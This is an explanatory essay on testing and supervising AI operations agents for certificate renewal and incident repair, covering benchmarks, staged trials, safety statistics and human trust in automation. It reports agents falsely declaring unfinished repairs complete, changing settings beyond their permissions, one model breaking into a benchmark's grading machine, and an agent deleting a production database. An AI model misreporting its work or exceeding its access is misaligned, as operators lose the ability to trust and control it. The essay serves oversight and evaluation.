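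Typing a message to an agent may not stop it, because the model processes the message as more input. A reliable stop control withdraws the agent's credentials at the cloud provider and cancels its queued jobs. It should work from a phone and without relying on the agent, and staff should practise using it. It should also leave engineers' own tools working, because they may need them to repair the damage. Microsoft's worldwide shutdown in 2012 disabled its customers' tools.

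Stopping an agent instantly can leave a change half finished. For example, a server might have a new certificate but still have the old private key. The program that installs certificates should prepare both new files separately from the ones in use, then switch to them in a single step, so that a halt at any moment leaves a matching pair in use.

A halted agent also stops doing its routine work. If someone halts it during an incident and forgets to restart it, the next renewals may fail weeks later, much as Epic's did when nobody turned on automatic renewal. Each halt should open a ticket with a named owner and a date for deciding whether to restart the agent, and the ordinary renewal program should keep running in the meantime.

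### The handover record

Whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has done before trying anything else. When RELAY's rules run out, it passes the case to an AI agent with the current failure, the build files and the complete repair history. An agent that hands over to a person should give at least as much. Here is an invented record for a mail service whose certificate expired at 02:00 UTC:

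| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What users receive | All four mail servers present an expired certificate; the outside check last failed at 02:12 |
| Earlier state to return to | None, because the old certificate has expired |
| What the agent did | Requested a new certificate at 02:04 and 02:09; the authority refused both times |
| Changes still in place | None |
| Effects that nobody can undo | Two failed requests, which may count towards the authority's limit |
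| Why the agent stopped | Two attempts with the same result |
| Likely cause | A CAA record that someone added on 3 March doesn't allow this authority |
| Automation still running | The renewal program, which will try again at 03:00; the agent can only read |
| Proposed next step | Add the authority to the CAA record, which needs DNS permission |

The tools should record times, commands and results as the agent acts. The agent can add the likely cause and the next step, with links to its evidence, but a history it writes afterwards may leave out the most important change. The row on running automation has an instruction for the engineer to pause the 03:00 attempt if the record isn't fixed by then, because a third failed request could use up the authority's limit just before the correct request is made.

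## Testing an agent before giving it more authority

An agent can restore a service and still be wrong about what caused the outage, so the likely cause in its handover record needs checking. This happened on 3 June 2026 at MIT xPro, which runs MIT's online courses for professionals.

*MIX XPro Outage #7* (Patti, 2026) describes a renewal that began on 4 May, 30 days before the certificate expired. The proof of domain control never went through, and the certificate authority eventually discarded the order. The certificate expired at 3:29 p.m. Eastern time, and an alert at 3:38 reported that customers were getting error pages.

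At 4:27 an engineer asked Claude to read the logs and diagnose the problem. Claude found that the renewal program was stuck on an order that the certificate authority no longer had, and was waiting to retry. It recommended deleting the failed request so that the program would start a new one. The engineer deleted and re-created the certificate object by hand, and the site was working again at 4:38.

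Claude also tried to explain why the renewal had failed a month earlier. It suggested that the certificate authority had never managed to validate the DNS record, or that the renewal program had crashed before creating it. It also said "The Pulumi code itself is correct", referring to code for Pulumi, a tool that sets up cloud systems. The code it cited, which requests the certificate, does appear to have been correct. But the team traced the failure to other Pulumi code, which configures Fastly, the content delivery network in front of the site. A loop that should have skipped the site's back-end domain instead set Fastly to get a certificate for it. Patti doesn't explain how that blocked the renewal, but Fastly and the renewal program may have needed the same DNS record to prove control of the domain.

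Claude would get full marks on a test that checked only whether the site came back, but checking its diagnosis would show that it had ruled out the code as the cause too soon. If the team had closed the incident at 4:38, the loop could have blocked the next renewal, due in early August. An operator could reasonably let such an agent restart a stuck renewal alone, but a person should decide when to close the incident.

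This gap also appears in a larger test. Zhao and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 recorded failures, in which 76.0 per cent of answers named the right service but only 20.7 per cent identified all the root causes.

### Incident-Arena

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can repair a live system without damaging anything else. It has 20 tasks across three applications: an online shop, a business management system, and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. Some faults are wrong settings, such as too few database connections. Others are program defects or problems that appear while the system is running. The agent has an hour and can read logs and metrics. Its power to make changes varies, from using a few repair tools to rebuilding one service from its source code.

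When the agent says it has finished, two sets of hidden checks begin. The outcome checks send new traffic for three minutes and compare errors and response times with those of the healthy system. The safety checks restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. They also verify that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact. A run must pass both sets. Fu and colleagues confirmed that, on every task, their reference repair passes and doing nothing fails.

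They ran ten models 3,000 times in all. The table averages each model's results over all its settings for reasoning effort.

| Model | Runs passed | Average chance of passing the same task five times in a row | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 33% | Ran out of time or steps |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 27% | Stopped before the service recovered |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 18% | Stopped before the service recovered |
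| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 10% | Ran out of time or steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 14% | Repair didn't last |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 9% | Changed something it wasn't permitted to |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 4% | Repair didn't last |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 5% | Changed something it wasn't permitted to |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 5% | Repair didn't last |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 4% | Ran out of time or steps |

The highest pass rate at a single setting was 64.3 per cent. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

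The middle column matters most for unattended work, because an agent that renews certificates will face the same problem many times. GPT-6 Astra passes more than half its runs, but its chance of passing a given task five times in a row averages only one in three.

Agents often found the right repair quickly. They made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55 per cent of runs they made every change in the reference repair. Yet only 59 per cent of those complete repairs passed. About half of the failures came from agents that stopped too soon, for example while a queue was still clearing or before they had removed duplicate records created by the fault. Most of the other failures came from a safety check, sometimes because the agent kept adjusting a setting it had already corrected. In 38 runs, the agent raised the database connection limit to a good value and then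 raised it past the permitted maximum.

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. Of the agents that made a complete repair, those that declared the work finished within two minutes of the repair passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those that took ten minutes or more. Failing runs may be slower partly because an agent that still sees errors has a reason to keep working. But the pattern held within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough runs to compare, so differences in task difficulty don't fully explain it.

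The agents' reports of success were poor evidence. In tasks with several faults, 595 runs made only part of the reference repair. The agents declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent still reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test that ran just before the fault returned. After a certificate repair, a single successful connection could mislead an agent in the same way, for instance if the connection reached the only server with the new file. The outside check should therefore cover every server and repeat for several minutes.

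In 448 of the failures, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. The agents couldn't see the checks, so some of these changes may have looked to them like sensible repairs. An agent can't deliberately stay within limits it doesn't know about, which is a reason to enforce them through credentials, as with the certificate tasks in the earlier table.

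None of the 20 tasks involves a certificate, and 13 use the same chat service. The benchmark also targets known weaknesses of leading models, so a 59 per cent pass rate doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra would fail at 41 per cent of routine operations work. No people attempted the tasks, but Fu and colleagues cite another benchmark, on database faults, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of cases and the best automated system 17.9 per cent.

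### SRE-Marathon

In Incident-Arena, the agent starts with a known incident and can work on it for an hour. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that gives the agent a stream of alerts and no description of any incident. Each 90-minute run injects about 60 faults into one of three applications, with about six active at a time and a peak of 11. The faults include bugs in new code, wrong settings, failed deployments, broken dependencies and login failures, in proportions taken from a study of serious incidents at a large cloud service. The agent wakes every two minutes and has 110 seconds to act.

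For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for naming the service and the faulty part, and the last third for repairing it. It must earn them in that order. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for success at each step and 0 for failure, then:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right) \times \text{average over all faults of } \frac{a + ab + abc}{3}$$

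Here $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading a secret, and 0 otherwise. One attempt halves the whole score, even if the software blocks it, but none of the agents made one.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one call to a language model each time it ran. The second-best, at 33.5, was a runbook with no AI that used a table to match each kind of alert to one action, such as a rollback or a restart. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults while they were active, so nearly all the points came from detection and diagnosis.

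Tian and colleagues also measured how many user requests failed or were slow, compared with a run in which nobody did anything. Several methods harmed users more than doing nothing did. The runbook increased the harm by 11 per cent, and one of the agents increased it by 50 per cent. Small differences mean little, though, because an agent that never changed anything still did 7 per cent better than the run with no action.

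Agents may be able to do better than these results suggest. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of less than $8 a run. Each fault also disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, so an agent had few chances to repair it. In one run, Claude Code identified the failing service but tried two useless setting changes and a patch that the system rejected. It then chose the right rollback two minutes before the fault ended, too late for a repair to count. An agent with ten days to repair a failed renewal could have recovered from those mistakes.

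The effect of load is more relevant to certificates. One agent repaired half of the faults in runs with five faults, 18 per cent in runs with ten, and 0.6 per cent in the full runs. The shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, so load explains only part of the drop. But if a shared credential breaks and 100 certificates fail to renew, the agent will face many alerts at once, so an operator should test it on that case as well as on a single failure.

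### Benchmarks, deployments and controlled trials

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for an operations system by the strongest test that its makers have reported.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | How the system is meant to work |
| E1 | A benchmark, including planted faults | How systems compare on the same problems |
| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | How a system handles realistic cases in hindsight |
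| E3 | A user study, shadow running or deployment | That people can use it, though results may be no better |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether it speeds recovery, and what harm it does |

The grade applies only to the part that was tested. If a company runs an agent's data collector in production but tests its diagnoses on old incidents, the diagnoses get a grade of E2.

Twelve of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had some E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Of the two with write authority, Nissist had a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS had only benchmarks. The researchers found only one E4 result anywhere, for Narya, an older system that predicts hardware failures and picks from a short list of preventive actions. Its developers were able to measure the results in production over 15 months because the actions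 were few and the outcome was easy to count.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes agents with much wider authority. They repair routers, switches and other network equipment in a large production cloud. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that the agents resolve more than 90 per cent of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, in minutes instead of hours. They act unnecessarily in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and none of those actions affected customers.

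This is a deployment, so it would presumably earn E3. It shows that a large operator lets agents change real equipment and finds the results good enough to continue, which no benchmark can show. But Malik doesn't report how many incidents there were or which categories they fell into, and gives the measurement period only as "multiple months". One agent decides at the start whether each incident is within the system's ability, so the difficult ones go to people. Engineers might also have resolved the familiar incidents left to the agents faster than their average.

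The 90 per cent figure and the benchmark scores can both be accurate, because Azure's agents handle faults for which engineers have already written and checked a procedure, while Incident-Arena's tasks are meant to be hard. Restarting MIT's stuck renewal is routine work, but finding the loop in the Fastly code is hard. An operator needs its own test results for a particular task before it lets an agent do that task alone.

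### A path to wider authority

Zhao and colleagues recommend testing an agent on past incidents before live ones, and with read access before write access, without ever giving it authority beyond what has been tested. The table adapts this sequence to certificate work. The conditions are invented examples, and each operator would set its own before the trial begins.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on |
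|---|---|---|
| Replay | Diagnoses past failures from the records that existed when the alert fired | Finds the cause in 27 of 30 failures, reports no fault in ten healthy cases, and never recommends a barred action |
| Shadow running | Watches production and records what it would do, while engineers work without its advice | 60 days and 30 failures, with no harmful plan |
| Proposals only | Prepares changes for people to make | 100 proposals, with fewer than five that needed correction |
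| Reversible actions | Starts renewals, and installs certificates on one server at a time | 300 actions without harm, each followed until the next renewal |
| Wider authority | Submits installations on more servers to the staged release without approval | Review every three months |

Replay works best with incidents that the operator has never published. A model may have read about Bazel's outage in training and could recall the cause instead of working it out. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by planting new faults and blocking the agent's access to code-hosting sites. The operator also has to hide everything written after the alert, since a message from the engineer who found the cause would reveal it. Each case needs separate scores for restoring service and for explaining the failure.

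Replay can't show what would have happened if someone had carried out the agent's plan. To test that, the operator can set up a test domain and deliberately break it by retiring a DNS name, adding a CAA record or changing an access key, as happened at Bazel, OpenTelemetry and ImprovMX. The test system also needs firm limits. In an early version of Incident-Arena, the instructions left out something agents needed to submit their work, so Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine.

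**Shadow running** exposes the agent to timing and data that tests leave out. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of upgrades to software for robots and similar agents, compared isolated tests with shadow running. Shadow running found an average of 17 more cases per experiment in which an upgrade departed from policy. It also found eight cases of unstable retries, a fault the isolated tests never detected.

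Even one day of live testing can be useful. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks a production AI agent's output for made-up content. The program raised no false alarms in four offline test cases. On its first live run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat, and it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The developers corrected the rule before the program had any power to act, and it raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

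A quiet period like that is weak evidence that the program, or an agent that watches renewals, would catch a real problem. The earlier example of 1,000 certificates had 58 failed renewals a year, which is only nine or ten in 60 days. To reach 30 failures, the operator would have to plant about 20 more.

When an agent can only propose changes, it's better to record whether each change worked and whether later evidence confirmed the agent's diagnosis than to count approvals. Kiro's users approved nearly every prompt, so an approval doesn't show that anyone examined the change.

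A trial of **reversible actions** should begin with a frequent action that software can check automatically, according to Zhao and colleagues. Starting a certificate renewal qualifies, since the old certificate stays in service. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a written stop condition and a named authority that can stop the trial. The record should include the exact version of the agent, the number of actions, every alert, and the reason for any rollback.

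An agent should gain authority one category at a time. Malik's agents can act alone on one kind of incident while only advising on another. To gain authority in a category, they need good results over a minimum period on five measures: success rate, time to resolution, unnecessary actions, rollbacks, and how often people override them. For certificates, a category might be installing certificates from one certificate authority on one type of web server. Doing that well for a year would be little evidence that an agent can handle mail servers.

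### How much 300 harmless actions can show

Suppose an agent has carried out 300 actions and none did harm. If each action has a chance $p$ of doing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

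The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 actions, the bound is about 1 per cent.

The example organisation makes about 11,700 renewals a year. If the agent takes one action for each, a harm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 117 harmful actions a year. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 actions without harm can't rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

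| Actions in a row without harm | Time to collect them | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 day | 10% | 1,170 |
| 300 | 9 days | 1% | 117 |
| 3,000 | 3 months | 0.1% | 12 |
| 35,100 | 3 years | 0.009% | 1 |

To be 95 per cent confident that the agent causes no more than one harmful action a year on average, the operator needs three years without one, however many certificates it has. A stricter standard takes longer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels of confidence. At 99 per cent, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions after 300 harmless ones rises to about 1.5 per cent. If one of the 300 were harmful, the 95 per cent bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent, or 185 harmful actions a year.

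The calculation rests on several assumptions, and certificate work can break each of them:

- **The actions are independent.** If the agent installed 300 certificates in ten batches, and each batch would have succeeded or failed as a whole, the operator has really seen ten tests. The bound is then 26 per cent.
- **Future work resembles the trial.** A clean record on web servers during a quiet month doesn't cover mail servers or an emergency replacement.
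- **Someone would have noticed any harm.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. OpenTelemetry's CAA record took two months to cause an outage. If checks detect only half of the harm, the bound doubles to 2 per cent.
- **The operator chose the number in advance.** An agent that does harm in 1 per cent of its actions still has a 5 per cent chance of 300 clean ones in a row. If the operator restarts the count after each failure and keeps trying, even a bad agent will eventually pass.
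- **The agent acted alone.** If people approved all 300 actions, the clean record belongs to the agent and its reviewers together, and the harm rate could rise once the reviewers leave.

Reports of perfect safety need the same treatment. Malik found no harm to customers from unnecessary actions but doesn't give the number of actions. The upper bound on the rate of harm would be 1 per cent with 300 actions and 0.003 per cent with 100,000.

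The bound also counts all harmful actions equally, regardless of severity. If the agent can change only one server at a time and the release software undoes bad changes within minutes, an operator might accept 117 harmful actions a year. Deleting one key or database could be worse than all 117 combined, and no practical trial is long enough to show that an agent would never do so. The agent should stay barred from such deletions even after a long record without harmful actions.

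### When to reduce an agent's authority

Zhao and colleagues treat a promotion as something the operator can reverse, and they say it should lapse when the evidence behind it no longer applies. Malik's system does some of this automatically. If failures in one category pass a threshold, the agents lose authority for that category, and if failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. The table sets out similar rules for certificates.

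| What changes | New level of authority |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions, its tools or its memory | Shadow running, after the agent repeats the replay tests |
| One action does harm | Read only for that kind of task, until people understand the cause |
| People correct or reverse the agent more often than during the trial | Proposals only |
| The outside check stops, or no longer covers some servers | No writes to those servers |
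| The operator adds a new certificate authority or type of server | Starts again at replay for that category |

The first rule applies even when the new model is better on average, because it can still be worse on particular tasks. In Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent of its runs, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5. But on a task in which a stricter database mode stopped messages from being sent, it passed three of 15 runs, while Opus 5 passed nine. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it passed four runs to the older model's nine on one task, and three to the older model's eight on another. Chance may explain some of these drops, because there were many tasks and few runs of each. An operator whose agent mainly does one kind of task still needs to test the new model on that task.

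An agent can also change without a new model. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records what it learned after each incident as playbooks, which are instructions for fixing similar faults, and detectors, which are small programs that recognise those faults and retrieve the right playbook. This cut the time to repair recurring faults by 52 per cent. But after a month of work, the agent has different instructions from those it started with, and a mistaken playbook could repeat the same harmful repair each time its detector fires.

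*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends treating each version that changes during a trial as a new candidate, unless the operator has separately justified a method for testing an agent that keeps learning. Taken literally, this rule would prevent an agent that learns from every incident from ever collecting 300 actions on any one version. A workable compromise is to grant authority separately for each playbook. The agent could keep using tested playbooks without approval, but could only propose changes based on a new one. Li and colleagues keep all of this material as readable files with a version history, so an operator could enforce such a rule. In their system, a separate part writes the initial health checks, so that the part making repairs can't redefine success.

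Frequent updates limit how much evidence an operator can collect about each version of a model. At 11,700 actions a year, a trial of 300 actions takes nine days and is easily repeated after an update, but a trial of 3,000 takes three months. If the model changes every three months and the count starts again each time, the bound never falls below about 0.1 per cent, or 12 harmful actions a year. The operator can ask the vendor to keep the old version available while the new one runs in shadow. If the vendor replaces models without notice, the operator can run the replay tests every night and withdraw write access when the results change.

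## Why operators resist automation and why they trust it too much

A trial measures how an agent behaves, but the people working with it also change their behavior. Some refuse to let it do anything, while others stop checking it long before its record justifies that. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of useful automation disuse and excessive reliance on automation misuse.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

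Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers produce them when they forget how rare the real problem is. Suppose a program checks 1,000 certificates every day and wrongly reports one healthy certificate in 1,000, which makes 365 false alarms a year. The earlier example had 58 failed renewals a year, so about six in seven alarms would be false. An engineer who starts to ignore the alarms is responding reasonably to a poorly chosen setting.

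*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation leaves the remaining operators with a harder job. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. But operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than the everyday work did.

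They also lack a picture of what the system is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an engineer paged at 3 a.m. has to start work without it.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to detect such events, and then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to log readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

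Engineers could quickly lose practice at repairing certificate renewals. In the earlier example, alerts brought staff about 57 failed renewals a year, or nine or ten for each engineer in a team of six. If an agent repairs 95 per cent of them without help, the team is left with about three a year, or one per engineer every two years. Those three will tend to be the ones that were too hard for the agent.

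Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. A reader of Surfing Complexity sees the same problem in computing, where engineers build the automation and the technicians who come after them learn only the automation.

### What system administrators objected to

In the early 2000s, while IBM was promoting computer systems that would configure and repair themselves, its own researchers studied how system administrators worked. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, Barrett, Maglio and colleagues describe following database and web administrators for three to five days at a time and collecting nearly 200 hours of video.

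Haber and Bailey's *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies* draws on 16 visits to six sites and a survey of 101 administrators. The administrators preferred typing commands to using graphical tools. One called command-line tools the most "truthful and accurate" and complained that graphical ones had bugs and often showed out-of-date information. In the survey, 81 per cent found the command line more trustworthy, and only 4 per cent said the same of graphical tools. On ease of use, 47 per cent favoured graphical tools and 39 per cent the command line.

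These operators distrusted automation whose workings they couldn't see, but they weren't hostile to automation in general. They wrote scripts all the time, and some built their own monitoring. One administrator bought a monitoring tool with his own money. Before that, a system had once been practically useless for two days without anyone noticing.

The administrators also worried about getting back to a known state. One of them, whom the researchers call Christine, had to move some database tables on a production server and rehearsed the job on test servers first. In the last rehearsal, a script failed partway through because an editing slip had removed a semicolon. Christine and a colleague thought the script had created a faulty table, and they tried many commands to delete it before they realised the table didn't exist. Restoring the test system to its starting point took more than an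 hour, which could have meant an outage on a production server.

Operators also worried about blame. Christine's employer had contracts with strong penalties for downtime, and an unexpected outage could lead to long meetings about its cause. One database administrator told Haber and Bailey, "If data is lost…that is when you write your resume."

All three objections are sound, because each concerns something an operator can supply. Engineers need a preview if they can't see what a tool will change, an undo if they can't reverse a change, and the power to stop the tool if they will take the blame. AWS's agent already shows the exact operation and the steps to undo it before anyone approves. If an engineer still refuses once all of this is in place, they probably have another reason.

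### Giving up on automation after one mistake

Seeing an automated system make mistakes is often an unsound reason to reject it. In five experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants tie their pay to forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person. Some participants first saw the model perform better than the person overall but still make mistakes. They were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen it perform, even if they had also seen it beat the person. Participants lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

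An engineer can make the same error with certificates by comparing automation with perfection instead of with the people it replaces. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of manual renewals fail and 0.5 per cent of automatic ones do. A team with 11,650 renewals a year would have 233 failures by hand and about 58 by machine, so returning to manual renewal after one bad night would quadruple its failures.

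But engineers have a better reason to react to a single mistake than the participants did. A bad forecast affects only the thing it predicts, while a program that mishandles one mail server will probably mishandle every mail server of that type. It makes sense to stop the automation for similar servers until someone finds the cause, but not to take all 1,000 certificates back from it.

It can be hard to tell whether operators' objections to automation are sound. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge thinks status was part of the problem, since skilled workers had become watchers. But running the plant by hand at night also kept the operators able to do it, and nobody had otherwise arranged for that.

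### Objections to 47-day certificates

Because of the shorter lifetimes, organisations that have put off deciding whether to automate will now have to decide. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists the five issuers that abstained when the CA/Browser Forum approved the change, but not their reasons: Entrust, IdenTrust, Japan Registry Services, SECOM Trust Systems and TWCA. The vote is also weak evidence of what operators think, because most of the organisations that will have to install new certificates eight times a year had no vote.

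Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for how it affects people's work, and they warn that this can encourage both misuse and disuse.

Readers of Surfing Complexity raised two objections to the change. One reader described a company where the person who receives the expiry notice has to ask another team to start the renewal, and someone else approves it. The certificate then goes to a server, a specialised appliance or an outside supplier. This is a sound objection to following the present procedure eight times a year, but it is also a good argument for changing it.

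Another reader calls the system a cartel in which a few browser makers set the rules and a few authorities could refuse to serve a website. Better automation wouldn't change who holds that power. Shorter certificate lifetimes make the objection slightly stronger, because an owner who is refused renewal has less time to find another authority. They may have months with a 398-day certificate, but weeks at most with a 47-day one.

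The most recent figures come from DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates and software to manage them. It commissioned a survey of 1,001 technology and security decision makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The leading barriers to automation were incompatible older systems, at 25 per cent, and budgets, at 21 per cent. Both are practical problems that have little to do with trust. Some organisations have machines that no renewal program can reach.

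*Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the same survey that 34 per cent had an outage from an expired certificate in the past year, and that 70 per cent are preparing for shorter certificate lifetimes. DigiCert has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers. It also stresses that only 10 per cent "already have automation in place", but respondents gave that answer to a question about barriers. A company with partial automation and a tight budget might well have named its budget as the barrier, so the true share with some automation could be much higher. The survey also questioned managers, whose objections may differ from those of the engineers who do the renewals.

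### What happens when the automation fails

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in which people did a task with different amounts of automation. They ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51). But when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34). They also tended to know less about the state of the system (−0.29).

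The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For operations agents, that is roughly the step from reading to proposing. These experiments suggest that people may start to lose their ability to manage the system at that step, well before the agent gets write authority. Operators may still think of a proposing agent as safe because a person makes the change.

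In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the result applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of those four, worsened in one and did not change in two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested a return to manual work, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed operators ran a full simulator of a nuclear plant and understood the state of the plant better with more automation.

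They conclude that the trade-off holds for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, and that there is little evidence of it among experts. The finding about experts is less reassuring for certificates, because replacing one is fairly simple and the person who has to do it in an emergency may never have done it before, as at Bazel, where the experts were away. That engineer is arguably closer to a student with a few hours' training than to a licensed nuclear operator.

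### Approving, auto-approving and interrupting

The best data on how people supervise AI agents come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 per cent. But interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

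Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, it suggests, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some people may simply have changed the default setting at the time, which required approval for every step, to suit their preferences.

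Users' reasons for interrupting also weaken the case that they are catching mistakes. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrected Claude. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

An average interruption rate can also hide sessions that users barely watch. Suppose that all sessions are equally long, and that experienced users auto-approve 40 per cent of them and interrupt only 2 per cent of the turns in those. If they interrupt 14 per cent of turns in the other sessions, the average is still about 9 per cent. The published figures are as consistent with this pattern as with careful watching.

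Anthropic's later data suggest that the approvals people gave up weren't protecting them much. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since nearly all the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Someone has to plant a dangerous command to test whether users would catch it.

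Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

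Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5 per cent. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16. So a person who approves every step adds very little to such a filter, because the commands that get past it seem to be ones that people also find hard to spot.

The study has limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. People who see more than 50 prompts in a session may also differ from those who see few, so some of the decline may not be fatigue. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, finds the fatigue believable but notes that auto mode still missed 11 per cent. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

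Some users have gone further than auto-approving one session. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. These choices look less like supervision because they can outlast the reason for them.

Rising auto-approval is better evidence that operators have changed how they supervise agents than that they have become careless, but it is weak evidence that the new method works. Clicking through prompts was already a poor safeguard, but it is careless to drop it without replacing it.

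That matters more in production than in coding. As Anthropic points out, people can test and compare software before they release it, so an interruption a minute late usually does little harm. But PocketOS's agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. An agent that makes 11,700 renewals a year acts about 32 times a day, at all hours, and nobody will watch every renewal, ready to stop it. An engineer who auto-approves the agent's actions and goes to bed hasn't switched to watching and interrupting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

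### How resistance turns into over-trust

Barrett and colleagues suggested introducing automation as recommendations and letting it act alone once administrators felt comfortable. But comfort is a poor test, because administrators grow more comfortable even when nobody is checking the automation's work.

Suppose an engineer at first refuses to let an agent install certificates. The team adds a preview of each change and a way to undo it, and the engineer agrees to a trial. In the first month, the engineer checks all 975 actions and finds nothing wrong. That takes days, so the engineer checks half in the second month and halves the share again each month after that. The table uses the rule of three to give the highest rate of harm that fits the evidence, first counting every action as evidence and then only the actions the engineer checked.

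| After | Actions taken | Actions checked | Harmful actions a year, counting every action | Harmful actions a year, counting only checked ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 975 | 975 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 months | 2,925 | 1,706 | 12 | 21 |
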